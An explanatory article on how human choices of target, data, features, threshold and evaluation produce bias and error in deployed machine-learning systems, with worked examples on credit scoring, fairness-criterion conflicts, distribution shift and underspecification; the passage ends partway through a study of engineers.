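# How human design choices and mismatched use cause bias and error in deployed AI systems

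## How an AI system is built and where human choices enter it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program that turns the information it receives into predictions, recommendations, decisions or text. Most current systems rely on machine learning, in which developers run a procedure that finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases, rather than write out every rule. Lenders use such systems to judge applications, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and police forces to search for faces. Developers build chatbots, which answer questions on almost any subject, through a longer version of the same process.

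An AI system learns patterns from data, but people decide what it should predict, whose records it learns from, how to test it and what happens to its output. Many of the errors seen in use come from one of these decisions.

### One loan system from start to finish

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) uses a hypothetical loan-approval system as its running example. The team building the system first chooses which population to gather data on, which could be everyone who lives in the state, people who have applied for loans before, or people with credit cards. Someone who has always paid cash and never borrowed appears only in the first group. The team then draws a sample from the chosen population, often by using an existing dataset.

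The developers next define the target, which is what the system should judge. A lender wants to know who is creditworthy, but creditworthiness can't be recorded directly, so the developers choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in. They attach it to each past borrower as a label, the recorded answer from which the system learns. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) describes how lenders build a credit scorecard, a table that adds or subtracts points for facts about an applicant. The usual label is whether the borrower fell 90 days behind within a fixed period. Under that definition, a borrower who pays every instalment 80 days late counts as a good one. The label also exists only for people who got a loan. Nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid, so past refusals limit what a new system can learn.

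The developers also choose the features, the facts about each person that the system may use. Credit files often hold hundreds of possible features, and developers still shortlist them partly by judgment. In a demonstration on public data about 150,000 people, Poretschkin dropped age and number of dependants for ethical reasons.

Developers also have to decide how to handle missing data. Poretschkin put people with no recorded monthly income in a separate category, which is common practice. In one resulting scorecard, these people gain 2 points, while people who earn up to 3,000 a month lose 4. An applicant who leaves the income box empty therefore scores higher than one who truthfully reports a low income. This is consistent with the data, in which about 5.5% of people with missing incomes had defaulted, against 8.8% of those in the lowest income band. But a lender might still reject the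 rule if someone proposed it openly.

Training is mostly automated. The developers choose a type of model and an objective, which is a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The computer then adjusts the model to make that number small. In Suresh and Guttag's example, a team with 1,000 records might use 600 for training, 100 to compare candidate models and 300 for a final test. Poretschkin built one scorecard with automated selection of features and category boundaries, and another by hand. The two scorecards ranked people almost equally well, scoring 0.852 and 0.850 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, so the scores don't show which choices a person made.

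The team chooses how to measure success and which records to test the system on. These records usually come from the same dataset as the training records, so the test reveals little about how the system will perform on people unlike those in the dataset. Suresh and Guttag call the people a system is used on after release the "use population", which may not resemble the people in the dataset. Researchers have formalized this problem in mathematical proofs about wrong targets and changed populations.

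The finished model produces a score, such as an estimated risk of default between 0 and 1. Someone must still set a threshold, the score above which the system marks an application for refusal. A clerk then reads the result on a screen and acts on it. What the screen shows and whether the clerk may overrule the result are also design decisions.

The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement between the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and the student lender Earnest Operations, describes these steps at a real lender. The office announced it in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denies the allegations, so this is only the state's account. The state alleged that people at Earnest chose the variables and weights of the first refinancing model based on a hypothesis about who would default. One variable, the average default rate at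 the applicant's college or university, penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Until 2018, staff could override the model's recommendations, with no written policy on how to do so. Earnest then designed the model for another loan product at least partly to replicate those earlier decisions, and never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups. Staff who refused an applicant had to select a reason from a drop-down menu, and they selected a different reason if the true one wasn't listed. The allegations don't include the size of the racial gap, but they include human decisions at nearly every stage, some of which could not be found by studying the training data.

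Chatbots go through additional stages. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) compares the two life cycles. Developers first pre-train a general model on huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, without labels for any particular task. Then they fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples, write instructions that steer its output, and use people's judgments of its answers to train a second model, which guides further training. Human choices still enter, but at different points, such as when someone selects the text or decides what a good answer looks like. A rater's approval is a proxy for the quality of an answer, much as 90 days of arrears is a proxy for being a bad borrower.

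### Errors, thresholds and base rates

A system that sorts people into two groups can be wrong in two ways. When a lender uses one to predict default, a false positive is a person whom the system flags but who would have repaid, and a false negative is a person whom it passes but who defaults. How often each error happens depends partly on the base rate, which is how common the predicted condition is among the people the system is applied to. In Poretschkin's training data, 7,018 of 105,000 people had defaulted, a base rate of about 6.7%. The counts below apply that rate to 1,000 applicants, but the split between flagged and unflagged applicants is invented for illustration.

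| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would default | 45 | 22 (false negatives) | 67 |
| Would repay | 140 (false positives) | 793 | 933 |
| Total | 185 | 815 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate, the share of good borrowers whom the system wrongly flags, is 15% (140 out of 933). The share of refusals that are mistaken is much higher, about three in four, because only 45 of the 185 people flagged would have defaulted. The base rate of default is low, so 15% of the 933 good borrowers is more people than two thirds of the 67 who would default. With the same error rates and a base rate of 20%, slightly more than half of the flagged applicants would default. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, since this system is right about 838 people in 1,000, while one that flagged nobody would be right about 933.

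Now suppose that the lender raises the threshold, so that only the riskiest scores lead to refusal. False positives might fall from 140 to 70 and false negatives rise from 22 to 33. The model is the same as before. Which setting is better depends on whose losses count, because wrongful refusals fall on applicants and bad loans on the lender. (Suresh and Guttag make this point with the terms reversed: for them a "positive" is a recommendation to lend.)

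The threshold people choose also affects how fair a system appears. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that in credit scoring, the usual fairness measures compare decisions, not scores, so changing only the threshold can make a model look more or less fair.

All such systems make errors, but the errors are bias only if they consistently lean in one direction or fall more heavily on one group. Suppose 700 of the 933 good borrowers belong to one group and 233 to another, and the system wrongly flags 70 in each. The total is still 140, as in the table, but the false positive rate is 10% in the first group and 30% in the second. A system that overstated everyone's risk would also be biased, because its errors would lean in one direction. Such errors do not cancel out over many cases, as random errors tend to.

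Maghool and Ceravolo stress that bias has meaning only relative to a goal or a reference. For example, a credit score may match loan default records well for every group and still be biased as a measure of who could repay on fair terms.

Error and bias can arise without bad intent, unlike deliberate misuse, such as a lender adding a variable to keep out applicants of one race. Intentional and unintentional bias could produce identical error counts, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as internal messages. The law does not always require evidence of intent. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest "knew or should have known" that its practices were unfair, wording that covers carelessness as well as intent.

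### Seven sources of harm

Measuring a gap in error rates does not identify its cause. Suresh and Guttag sort the possible causes into seven types by the stage at which they enter. They call each type a "bias", mostly because earlier writers did, but they use the word for the cause rather than the resulting error.

*Historical bias* arises when a harmful pattern exists in the world, so it occurs even if developers sample and measure perfectly. For example, word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men because the texts used to train them do.

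*Representation bias* occurs when the development sample contains too few of some kind of person or case that the system will be used on. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million images, come from the United States and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on ImageNet did significantly worse at recognizing bridegrooms, for instance, in pictures from India or Pakistan.

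*Measurement bias* comes from a proxy that fits the target poorly, or fits it worse for some groups than for others. If a company judges its factories by the number of errors it observes, and watches one site more closely, it will find more errors there even if the quality of work is the same. The company may then see the higher count as a reason to watch that site even more closely.

*Aggregation bias* appears when one model serves groups for whom the same input means different things. Researchers studying the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago hired community members to interpret the posts. Some words that might convey aggression elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper.

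*Learning bias* occurs when a choice of model or objective widens a gap in performance between kinds of cases. When developers shrink a model, it can lose accuracy mainly on rare kinds of cases, because a model with limited capacity keeps the most frequent patterns.

*Evaluation bias* occurs when the test data do not represent the people the system will be used on. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% in IJB-A, two common face benchmarks, so a product could fail badly on them and still score well.

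*Deployment bias* is a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and the way people use it. For example, courts have used scores that estimate the risk of a future crime to help decide how long a person's sentence should be.

The categories overlap, as Suresh and Guttag acknowledge. The school default rate in Earnest's model could count as historical bias, since it carries past inequality between colleges into new decisions. It could also count as measurement bias, since it uses other people's defaults to estimate one person's ability to repay. Investigators can use the scheme to decide where to look for bias, but it does not estimate how often each source occurs.

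Suresh and Guttag's classification of biases remains in use in modified forms. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026), in *ECHO*, use five types. They treat historical bias as closely related to representation bias, and use "algorithmic bias" for uneven errors that come from the model's design. On deployment bias, Suresh and Guttag focus on systems that developers test as if they ran alone, when in practice a person interprets the output, while Tantalaki and colleagues focus on systems that were meant to assist people but end up deciding without them.

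### Preexisting, technical and emergent bias

An older scheme, which Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published in 1996, divides bias in computer systems into three types. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) gives a compact version. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that exist before the system does, including the designer's own. Technical bias comes from solving design problems, for instance when developers force a matter of degree into fixed categories. The paper's example is a punch-card voting system whose layout and lengthy written directions led less educated voters to spoil their ballots. Emergent bias appears only once the system is in use, usually because the users or their values differ from what the designers had in mind. For example, American educational software that rewards competition can put pupils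 from a more cooperative culture at a disadvantage.

Friedman and colleagues define bias more narrowly than a statistician would. They call a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, so a systematic error without an unfair outcome does not qualify, nor does an isolated unfair outcome.

The two schemes match reasonably well, though not one to one. Suresh and Guttag suggest that preexisting bias corresponds to their historical bias when it consists of social stereotypes reflected in the data. The other matches are inferences from the definitions. Measurement bias can fall into two of the older categories: a label that records a prejudiced manager's opinion brings preexisting bias into the system, while a crude way of quantifying a quality introduces technical bias. Aggregation and learning bias are technical. Deployment bias is emergent. Representation bias is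 also emergent when the population changes after release, but it looks more like technical or preexisting bias when the sample was lopsided from the start. Evaluation bias has no obvious counterpart, perhaps because a poor benchmark mostly lets through errors that began elsewhere.

The older scheme adds a point about timing. Friedman and colleagues hold that designers can almost always identify preexisting and technical bias when they create or introduce a system, but can identify emergent bias only after real people use it. That delay is a strong reason to keep measuring after release. The claim about preexisting and technical bias seems optimistic for machine learning, where nobody writes down most of the rules and a developer may not know which choices mattered.

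### Why "the data is biased" is an incomplete diagnosis

Suresh and Guttag illustrate the problem with an example of two colleagues at a hospital. A researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks from patients' records, but it misses more of them in women. She suspects the training data included too few women who had heart attacks, so she adds more of their records, and the model improves. Her co-worker trains a model to predict candidates' suitability for a laboratory job from their résumés, using past human ratings as labels. The model rates women lower than men, and it still does after he collects many more examples of women.

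The data for both the heart-attack model and the hiring model could be called biased, but for different reasons. The heart-attack model had accurate labels but too few for women, which is representation bias. The hiring model used ratings as a stand-in for ability, so if the raters marked women down, adding more records would only repeat the error. This is measurement bias, and fixing it requires a better label. The example is invented, so it isn't evidence of how common either bias is, but it shows that the same symptom can require different fixes.

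The phrase also implies that data is simply found, when people chose whom to record and what to write down, and it leaves out everything that happens afterwards. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, disputes the belief that a model merely reflects its dataset, and argues that better design choices can reduce harm with less effort than comprehensive data collection. *Bias in the Machine?*, an article on AI ethics, draws on Hooker to argue that developers can repair data only if they know in advance which sensitive attributes lead to harm and have complete, reliable records of them. Developers rarely meet both conditions, and even when they do, the model may pick up the same distinction through a proxy.

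Experimental evidence supports the claim that choices after data collection matter. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) used one set of US census records to build models that predict which people on low incomes had public health insurance. They listed nine routine design decisions, such as whether to group ages into bands, which type of model to use and where to put the cut-off, and ran all 61,440 combinations. For each one they computed a fairness score from the differences in error rates between racial groups, where 0 means no difference and 1 the largest possible. The scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1 and were only weakly related to how well the models performed. An obscure decision, how to divide the records between training and test sets, had the most influence and alone explained 37.5% of the variation in fairness scores. Its interaction with the cut-off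 explained another 31%.

Simson and colleagues then kept the models fixed and varied only the evaluation, for example by testing on a single county or merging all minority groups into one. The fairness score changed by at least 0.9 for 94.5% of the models. A developer could choose an evaluation because it gives a flattering result, which Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking", or could choose the same evaluation out of habit.

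The full width of these ranges probably overstates how far routine choices shift the error rates of larger groups. The standard version of the score is the largest gap between any two racial groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the training records. With so few people in that group, a handful of wrong predictions can push the score close to 1.

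## What theory shows about wrong targets and changed populations

Simson and colleagues measured how much design choices mattered in one set of census records. Mathematical results instead show what must happen in any dataset that meets their stated assumptions. The results below, most of which need only arithmetic, concern systems that predict the wrong thing, fairness measures that conflict, systems moved to a new population, and models that score equally well in testing but behave differently afterwards.

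### A perfect predictor of the wrong thing

Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra care to its sickest patients. The target is need, defined here as the number of units of care a patient requires. Nobody has recorded need, so the developers use the cost of each patient's care as a proxy. That cost is $1,000 per unit of need for patients in group A, but only $700 for patients in group B, who have more trouble getting care and so receive less of it for the same illness.

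The hospital admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least 10,000 dollars. If the system predicts cost perfectly, a patient in group A reaches the cut-off at a need of 10, and a patient in group B reaches it at a need of about 14.3 (10,000 ÷ 700). Of two patients with a need of 12, the hospital therefore admits the one in group A, who costs 12,000 dollars, but not the one in group B, who costs 8,400 dollars.

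More data would not help, because the predictions of cost are already perfect. A lower cut-off would admit more people from both groups, but group B patients would still have to be 43% sicker than group A patients to qualify. A separate cut-off of $7,000 for group B would remove the gap, but the developers could not choose that figure without a measure of need, which they lacked.

*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. The example suggests that this is because developers normally test a system against its labels. Here the labels contain the error, so testing reveals no mistakes in either group. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found this problem in an algorithm that hospitals were using.

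The same reasoning applies wherever people record the proxy differently for different groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of arrests. Police arrest Black and White people at different rates even when they commit the same offense, particularly for minor drug crimes, so a model that predicts arrest can overstate the risk that Black defendants will reoffend. Developers sometimes predict arrests for violent crime instead, which researchers believe are less distorted. Suresh and Guttag point to medical diagnoses, which serve as a proxy for illness but miss more cases in some groups.

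When a system predicts the wrong target, adding useful information can make it worse. Suppose that each group makes up half the patients at every level of need, and that the system is given a patient's need but not their group. Its best prediction of cost is then 850 dollars per unit of need, which is too low for everyone in group A and too high for everyone in group B. But patients in both groups now reach the cut-off at the same need, about 11.8, so the system is a better guide to need than it would be with group information, even though it predicts cost less accurately.

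Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove generally that adding a feature to a model trained on a proxy can make it worse at predicting the true target. Under a fairly mild mathematical condition, this happens when, among people who are otherwise alike, the feature is related to the proxy in one direction and to the target in the other, or is unrelated to the target. If the proxy differs from the target only by random noise, the usual advice to include more information holds.

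The main illustration compares two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer offenses, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. A model given the neighborhood as an input will correctly predict more future arrests for that person, but a user who reads the score as a risk of crime will wrongly conclude that the person is more likely to offend.

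Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. Nobody observes all crime, so they simulated the true offenses. Leaving out location helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas offended less than similar people elsewhere, and hurt when they assumed that those people offended sufficiently more. They could measure the target more directly in synthetic patient records modeled on real ones. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and one with 128 that excluded past costs and demographic facts. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients.

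### Why equal error rates and equal predictive value conflict

Even with the right target and accurate labels, a system can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. This happened with COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been labeled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was correct about equally often for both groups.

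Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both statements could be true, and that one largely follows from the other. Her argument also uses sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition. Suppose both measures are 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants, but half of one group reoffends and 30% of the other does.

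| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and flagged (60% of these) | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged (the row above ÷ 0.6) | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The same steps work with symbols. Let p be the base rate, s the sensitivity and v the predictive value. The people correctly flagged make up a share s × p of the group. For each of them, the system wrongly flags (1 − v)/v others. Dividing the number wrongly flagged by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives Chouldechova's identity:

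false positive rate = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

If sensitivity and the share of flags that are correct are the same in two groups but the base rate is not, the false positive rates must differ. This identity holds however the system works, so no redesign can avoid it. The lender or court can only choose which measure differs between the groups. To lower the first group's false positive rate from 40% to 17%, the system could flag far fewer people, but its sensitivity in that group would drop to 26%. If it kept its sensitivity instead, 78% of flags would be correct in the first group and 60% in the second.

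Chouldechova applied this to 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among White defendants, so some gap in error rates was unavoidable at any cut-off where a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. She also showed that if every defendant flagged as high risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum, the average difference in penalty between people in the two groups who do not reoffend equals the gap in false positive rates times the range of penalties. With the rates in the table and a range of 12 months, people in the first group who do not reoffend would serve 2.7 months longer on average.

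Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, extend the conflict from yes-or-no flags to scores. They consider three requirements. The score should be calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 20% of the people who score 0.2 have the condition. The average score of people who have the condition should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who do not have it.

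If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the condition. If the average score is y for people who have it and x for people who do not, then a group with base rate p satisfies (1 − p)x + py = p. This becomes x + y = 1 at a base rate of 0.5, and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3 at a base rate of 0.3. Both equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. The result applies to scores from any source, including human judges.

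The exception for perfect prediction applies even when the label is the wrong target. The hospital system from the earlier example predicts perfectly whether a patient will cost 10,000 dollars, so it passes all three tests when cost is the label. It still turns away a patient in group B who is sicker than some of the patients it admits from group A. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a similar finding in hiring by Sariola and colleagues. Resampling the data to equalize base rates seemed to produce parity on the usual measures, but they still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from audit studies, which test employers' behavior directly.

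### How severe the conflict is in practice

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few people would insist on. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if all three conditions nearly hold, then either prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. But "nearly" can include a wide range of values. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real datasets in which allowing small differences was enough to find many models that were approximately fair by several supposedly incompatible measures.

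In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They prove that miscalibration within groups and differences in average scores between groups, suitably weighted, add up to the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the outcome is spread across the groups. For two groups of equal size with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, this measure is about 0.21. Halving the model's mean squared error would halve the total. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one form to the other, and one that lowers accuracy adds to the total.

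The identity gives unfairness against a group and unfairness in its favor opposite signs, so unfairness at one point can cancel unfairness at another. A total near zero could therefore hide two large problems.

Smola and Smola (2026) note in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers on educational and employment tests had found conflicts between definitions of fairness by the 1970s. They prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair, because if the two groups' data differ at all, the model will violate some criterion not on the list. The proof relies on a very demanding definition of fairness, under which any measurable difference between the groups counts. A regulator concerned with a few specific harms could reasonably stop at a short list. Smola and Smola also show that approximate fairness is achievable, but that it reduces predictive power, and the reduction grows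 with the gap in base rates.

### Which criterion should count

If the criteria conflict, some of them may not be requirements of fairness. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) defends this view with a thought experiment. Each person receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The system uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It is hard to see how this could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

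In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 0.75 and 8 have coins labeled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labeled 0.6 and 10 have coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as labeled, each room gets 10 heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. The system violates every one of the 11 criteria that Hedden examines except calibration within groups. This happens because the labels in room B are all close to 0.5.

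Corbett-Davies and Goel had made the same statistical point about real groups. Error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group, so an accurate system will normally have different error rates for different groups. Forcing the rates to be equal means misclassifying someone. To lower the false positive rate in room B to 30%, the system would have to predict tails for some people whose coins favor heads. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) argues that popular fairness constraints often leave marginalized groups worse off, and can do the same to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel generally prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone, though they accept exceptions, such as a college that values a diverse student body.

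Hedden acknowledges that his example is limited because people do not get their race or credit history at random. Critics writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute add that most machine learning systems predict a person's behavior from data about many other people, whereas the coin's label describes only that coin. They conclude that the criteria Hedden rejects could still be necessary for fairness in some cases.

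Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the claim, often made by calibration's defenders, that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score could be calibrated by race but not by age, or by each separately but not for older Black women. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, so calibration by race alone does not settle what a score means for a particular person.

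A lender can also use a calibrated score to discriminate deliberately. If half the residents of a neighborhood have a 5% risk of default and half have a 35% risk, a bank that ignores income and credit history would give everyone a score of 20%. The score is calibrated because one in five residents does default, but the bank can use it to refuse loans to all the low-risk residents. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this with redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighborhood.

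Calibration also doesn't show that developers took special care. In *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove that ordinary training produces calibration by group on its own in many settings. They also show that as a model gets closer to the best possible score, its error rates become more unequal across groups. This is consistent with Elzayn and Goldin's result, since the total may shrink while a larger share of it consists of unequal scores for people with the same outcome.

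So calibration looks like a sensible but low minimum. Beyond it, the choice of criterion, like the choice of threshold, depends on whose losses matter, which can't be determined mathematically. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates this with innocent people in jail. Someone could count them as a share of everyone in jail, which corresponds to predictive value, or as a share of all innocent people, which corresponds to the false positive rate. The same harm can look much larger by one measure than by the other.

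### The same system in a new population

In the loan example, a higher base rate made the system's flags more reliable. Flags can become less reliable when a system moves to a place with a lower base rate. Suppose developers build a test for a disease in a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have it. The test correctly flags 90% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of people without it (its specificity). A health service then uses the test to screen the general public, of whom 2% have the disease.

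| Per 1,000 people | Clinic (30%) | Public (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 300 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 270 | 18 |
| Do not have it | 700 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 98 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 79% | 16% |

The test gives the right result for 900 people in 1,000 in both settings, but a doctor who learned to trust a positive result in the clinic would be wrong to trust one about five times out of six in the screening program. According to Chouldechova's identity, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5%, with the same sensitivity, for a positive result to be right 79% of the time among the public.

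This is one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. Researchers usually distinguish three kinds by what changes and what stays the same.

In a shift in inputs, often called covariate shift, the mix of people changes but the relation between their characteristics and the outcome does not. Suppose 5% of a lender's high-income applicants default, and 15% of its low-income applicants. If the lender moves from an area where 80% of applicants have high incomes to one where 20% do, the overall default rate rises from 7% to 13%, but the model's score for each income band is still correct. The model is less reliable when the new area has many people of a kind that was rare in the training data, because it had few examples of them to learn from. Suresh and Guttag give the examples of using data from Boston in Indianapolis, and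 using 30-year-old data from Boston in Boston today.

In a shift in base rates, often called label shift, the condition becomes more or less common, but people who have it look the same as before, and so do people who don't, as in the disease test example. Developers can correct for this kind of shift if they know the new base rate. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine (90% divided by 10%), which raises them from 30:70 to 270:70 in the clinic and from 2:98 to 18:98 among the public. The same calculation can adjust a risk score without retraining the model.

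People with the same characteristics can start to have different outcomes than before, a change often called concept shift. If interest rates rise and borrowers with identical files default twice as often, a score of 10% now corresponds to a risk of 20%. Reweighting old records won't fix this, because they describe a relation between characteristics and outcomes that no longer holds. Developers need new outcome data to correct for the shift, and monitoring usually can't detect it without that data.

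In practice, these changes tend to occur together. Cases in the general public may be milder and harder to detect than cases in a clinic. If sensitivity also fell to 70% in the screening example, the test would find 14 of the 20 people with the disease, and only about one in eight positive results would be correct.

### Models that tests cannot tell apart

A model that had learned the true relation between characteristics and outcomes would still predict well after a shift in inputs, but good test scores don't show that a model has learned it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The process picks one of these models more or less arbitrarily,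 and they may behave quite differently on data from other sources.

Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference, but not β and D separately. A growth rate of 0.2 fits both a β of 0.3 with 10 infectious days (0.3 − 0.1) and a β of 0.7 with 2 infectious days (0.7 − 0.5). In the model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 5% in the second. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, forecasts that fitted the early data identically had peaks orders of magnitude apart, depending on the value of D at which the computer started its search.

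D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in real genetic data. Genetic variants often occur together in clusters, so developers of genetic risk scores pick one variant to represent each cluster. The researchers built 1,000 scores for eye pressure that differed only in these picks. The scores performed about equally well on British test records. On records from people classed as "non-British", performance varied far more, and a score's rank was only weakly correlated with its rank in the first test (0.135, where 1 would be an identical ranking). A standard method of picking variants did no better than picking them at random.

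For larger models, the researchers changed small details such as the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values and the order in which it sees examples. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the seed, and all scored within a fraction of a percentage point of 75.9% on the usual test. They then ran stress tests, which measure performance on particular subgroups, on altered data, or on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. In every field they studied, including medical imaging and prediction from patient records, models with similar scores on the usual test performed differently on the stress tests. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of prostate cancer, still treats underspecification as a problem in medicine.

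Underspecification is related to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that works in the training data but is not what its developers intended. For example, a system for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this case from underspecification. The ink carried information from the doctor's examination that the picture of the mole lacked, so a model needed it to get the best possible test score, and any well-trained copy would have used it. If the shape of the mole had predicted cancer just as well, the problem would have been underspecification, because some copies might have used the shape and others the ink with the same test scores. Retraining a model several times and comparing the copies can reveal underspecification, but not a shortcut that every copy uses.

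It is less clear how far this applies to today's large pre-trained models. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of an image model pre-trained on about 300 million pictures. They found this model underspecified too, so shared pre-training did not remove the problem. But it was far smaller than current chatbots, and repeating the full experiment with a large language model would mean training it many times.

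Two papers on language models examine a different kind of underspecification, in users' instructions. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) finds that much of the models' sensitivity to wording comes from prompts that say too little about the task, and that fuller instructions reduce it. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on programming tasks with details missing. For between 50.3% and 73.0% of the incomplete descriptions in one set of short tasks, depending on the model and setting, all ten programs that a model wrote behaved the same way. They followed a single reading of the task, often a wrong one, so the user could not tell from their consistency that other readings existed. As in D'Amour and colleagues' finding, something left unstated gets decided arbitrarily, but these results don't show whether two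 separately trained chatbots with equal test scores would behave differently in use.

### How often and how badly

None of these results shows how common the failures are. The hospital example holds for any difference in cost, but the size of the harm depends on how large the difference is, which someone has to measure. If care for group B cost 950 dollars per unit of need instead of 700, its patients would qualify at a need of 10.5, and few people would notice.

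The conflict between criteria can also be small or large, although the theorem holds either way. With sensitivity and predictive value both at 0.6, base rates of 31% and 30% would force the false positive rates apart by less than one percentage point. The base rates in the Broward County data, 51% and 39%, would force a gap of about 16 points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that in small groups, standard fairness measures often flag differences that are mostly noise.

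Theory also can't show which deployed systems have a bad proxy. Finding out requires data on the target itself, or on something closer to it than the label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could get such data for chronic disease but not for crime. D'Amour and colleagues show that equally accurate models can diverge, but how much they diverge in a given hospital or bank depends on how its cases differ from the test data. The derivations also take the developers' choice of proxy, threshold and test as given, and don't explain why people make those choices or how others respond to the output.

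## Experiments on the people who build AI systems and the people who use them

Researchers can use experiments to study how developers make choices and how users respond to a system's output. They can randomly assign engineers to different training data, or doctors to different advice, and attribute a difference in results to the assignment rather than to differences between the people in each group. However, these experiments are often less realistic, because a task that researchers can control is usually simpler than the actual job.

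### Engineers with good data and bad data

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers each write a program that predicts people's math skills from the biographical details on a job application. Roughly four in five were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a large university, where the task counted toward their grade, and the others were freelancers. Each engineer applied the finished program to 20,000 people whose scores on an international math test the researchers already had, so the researchers could check the resulting 8.2 million predictions.

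The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received a representative sample, and the other three received a skewed sample of people who fit common expectations about who is good at math. Of those three, one received only the sample, one also got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder plus a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for skewed samples. Within every group, the researchers also varied the rewards for accurate predictions.

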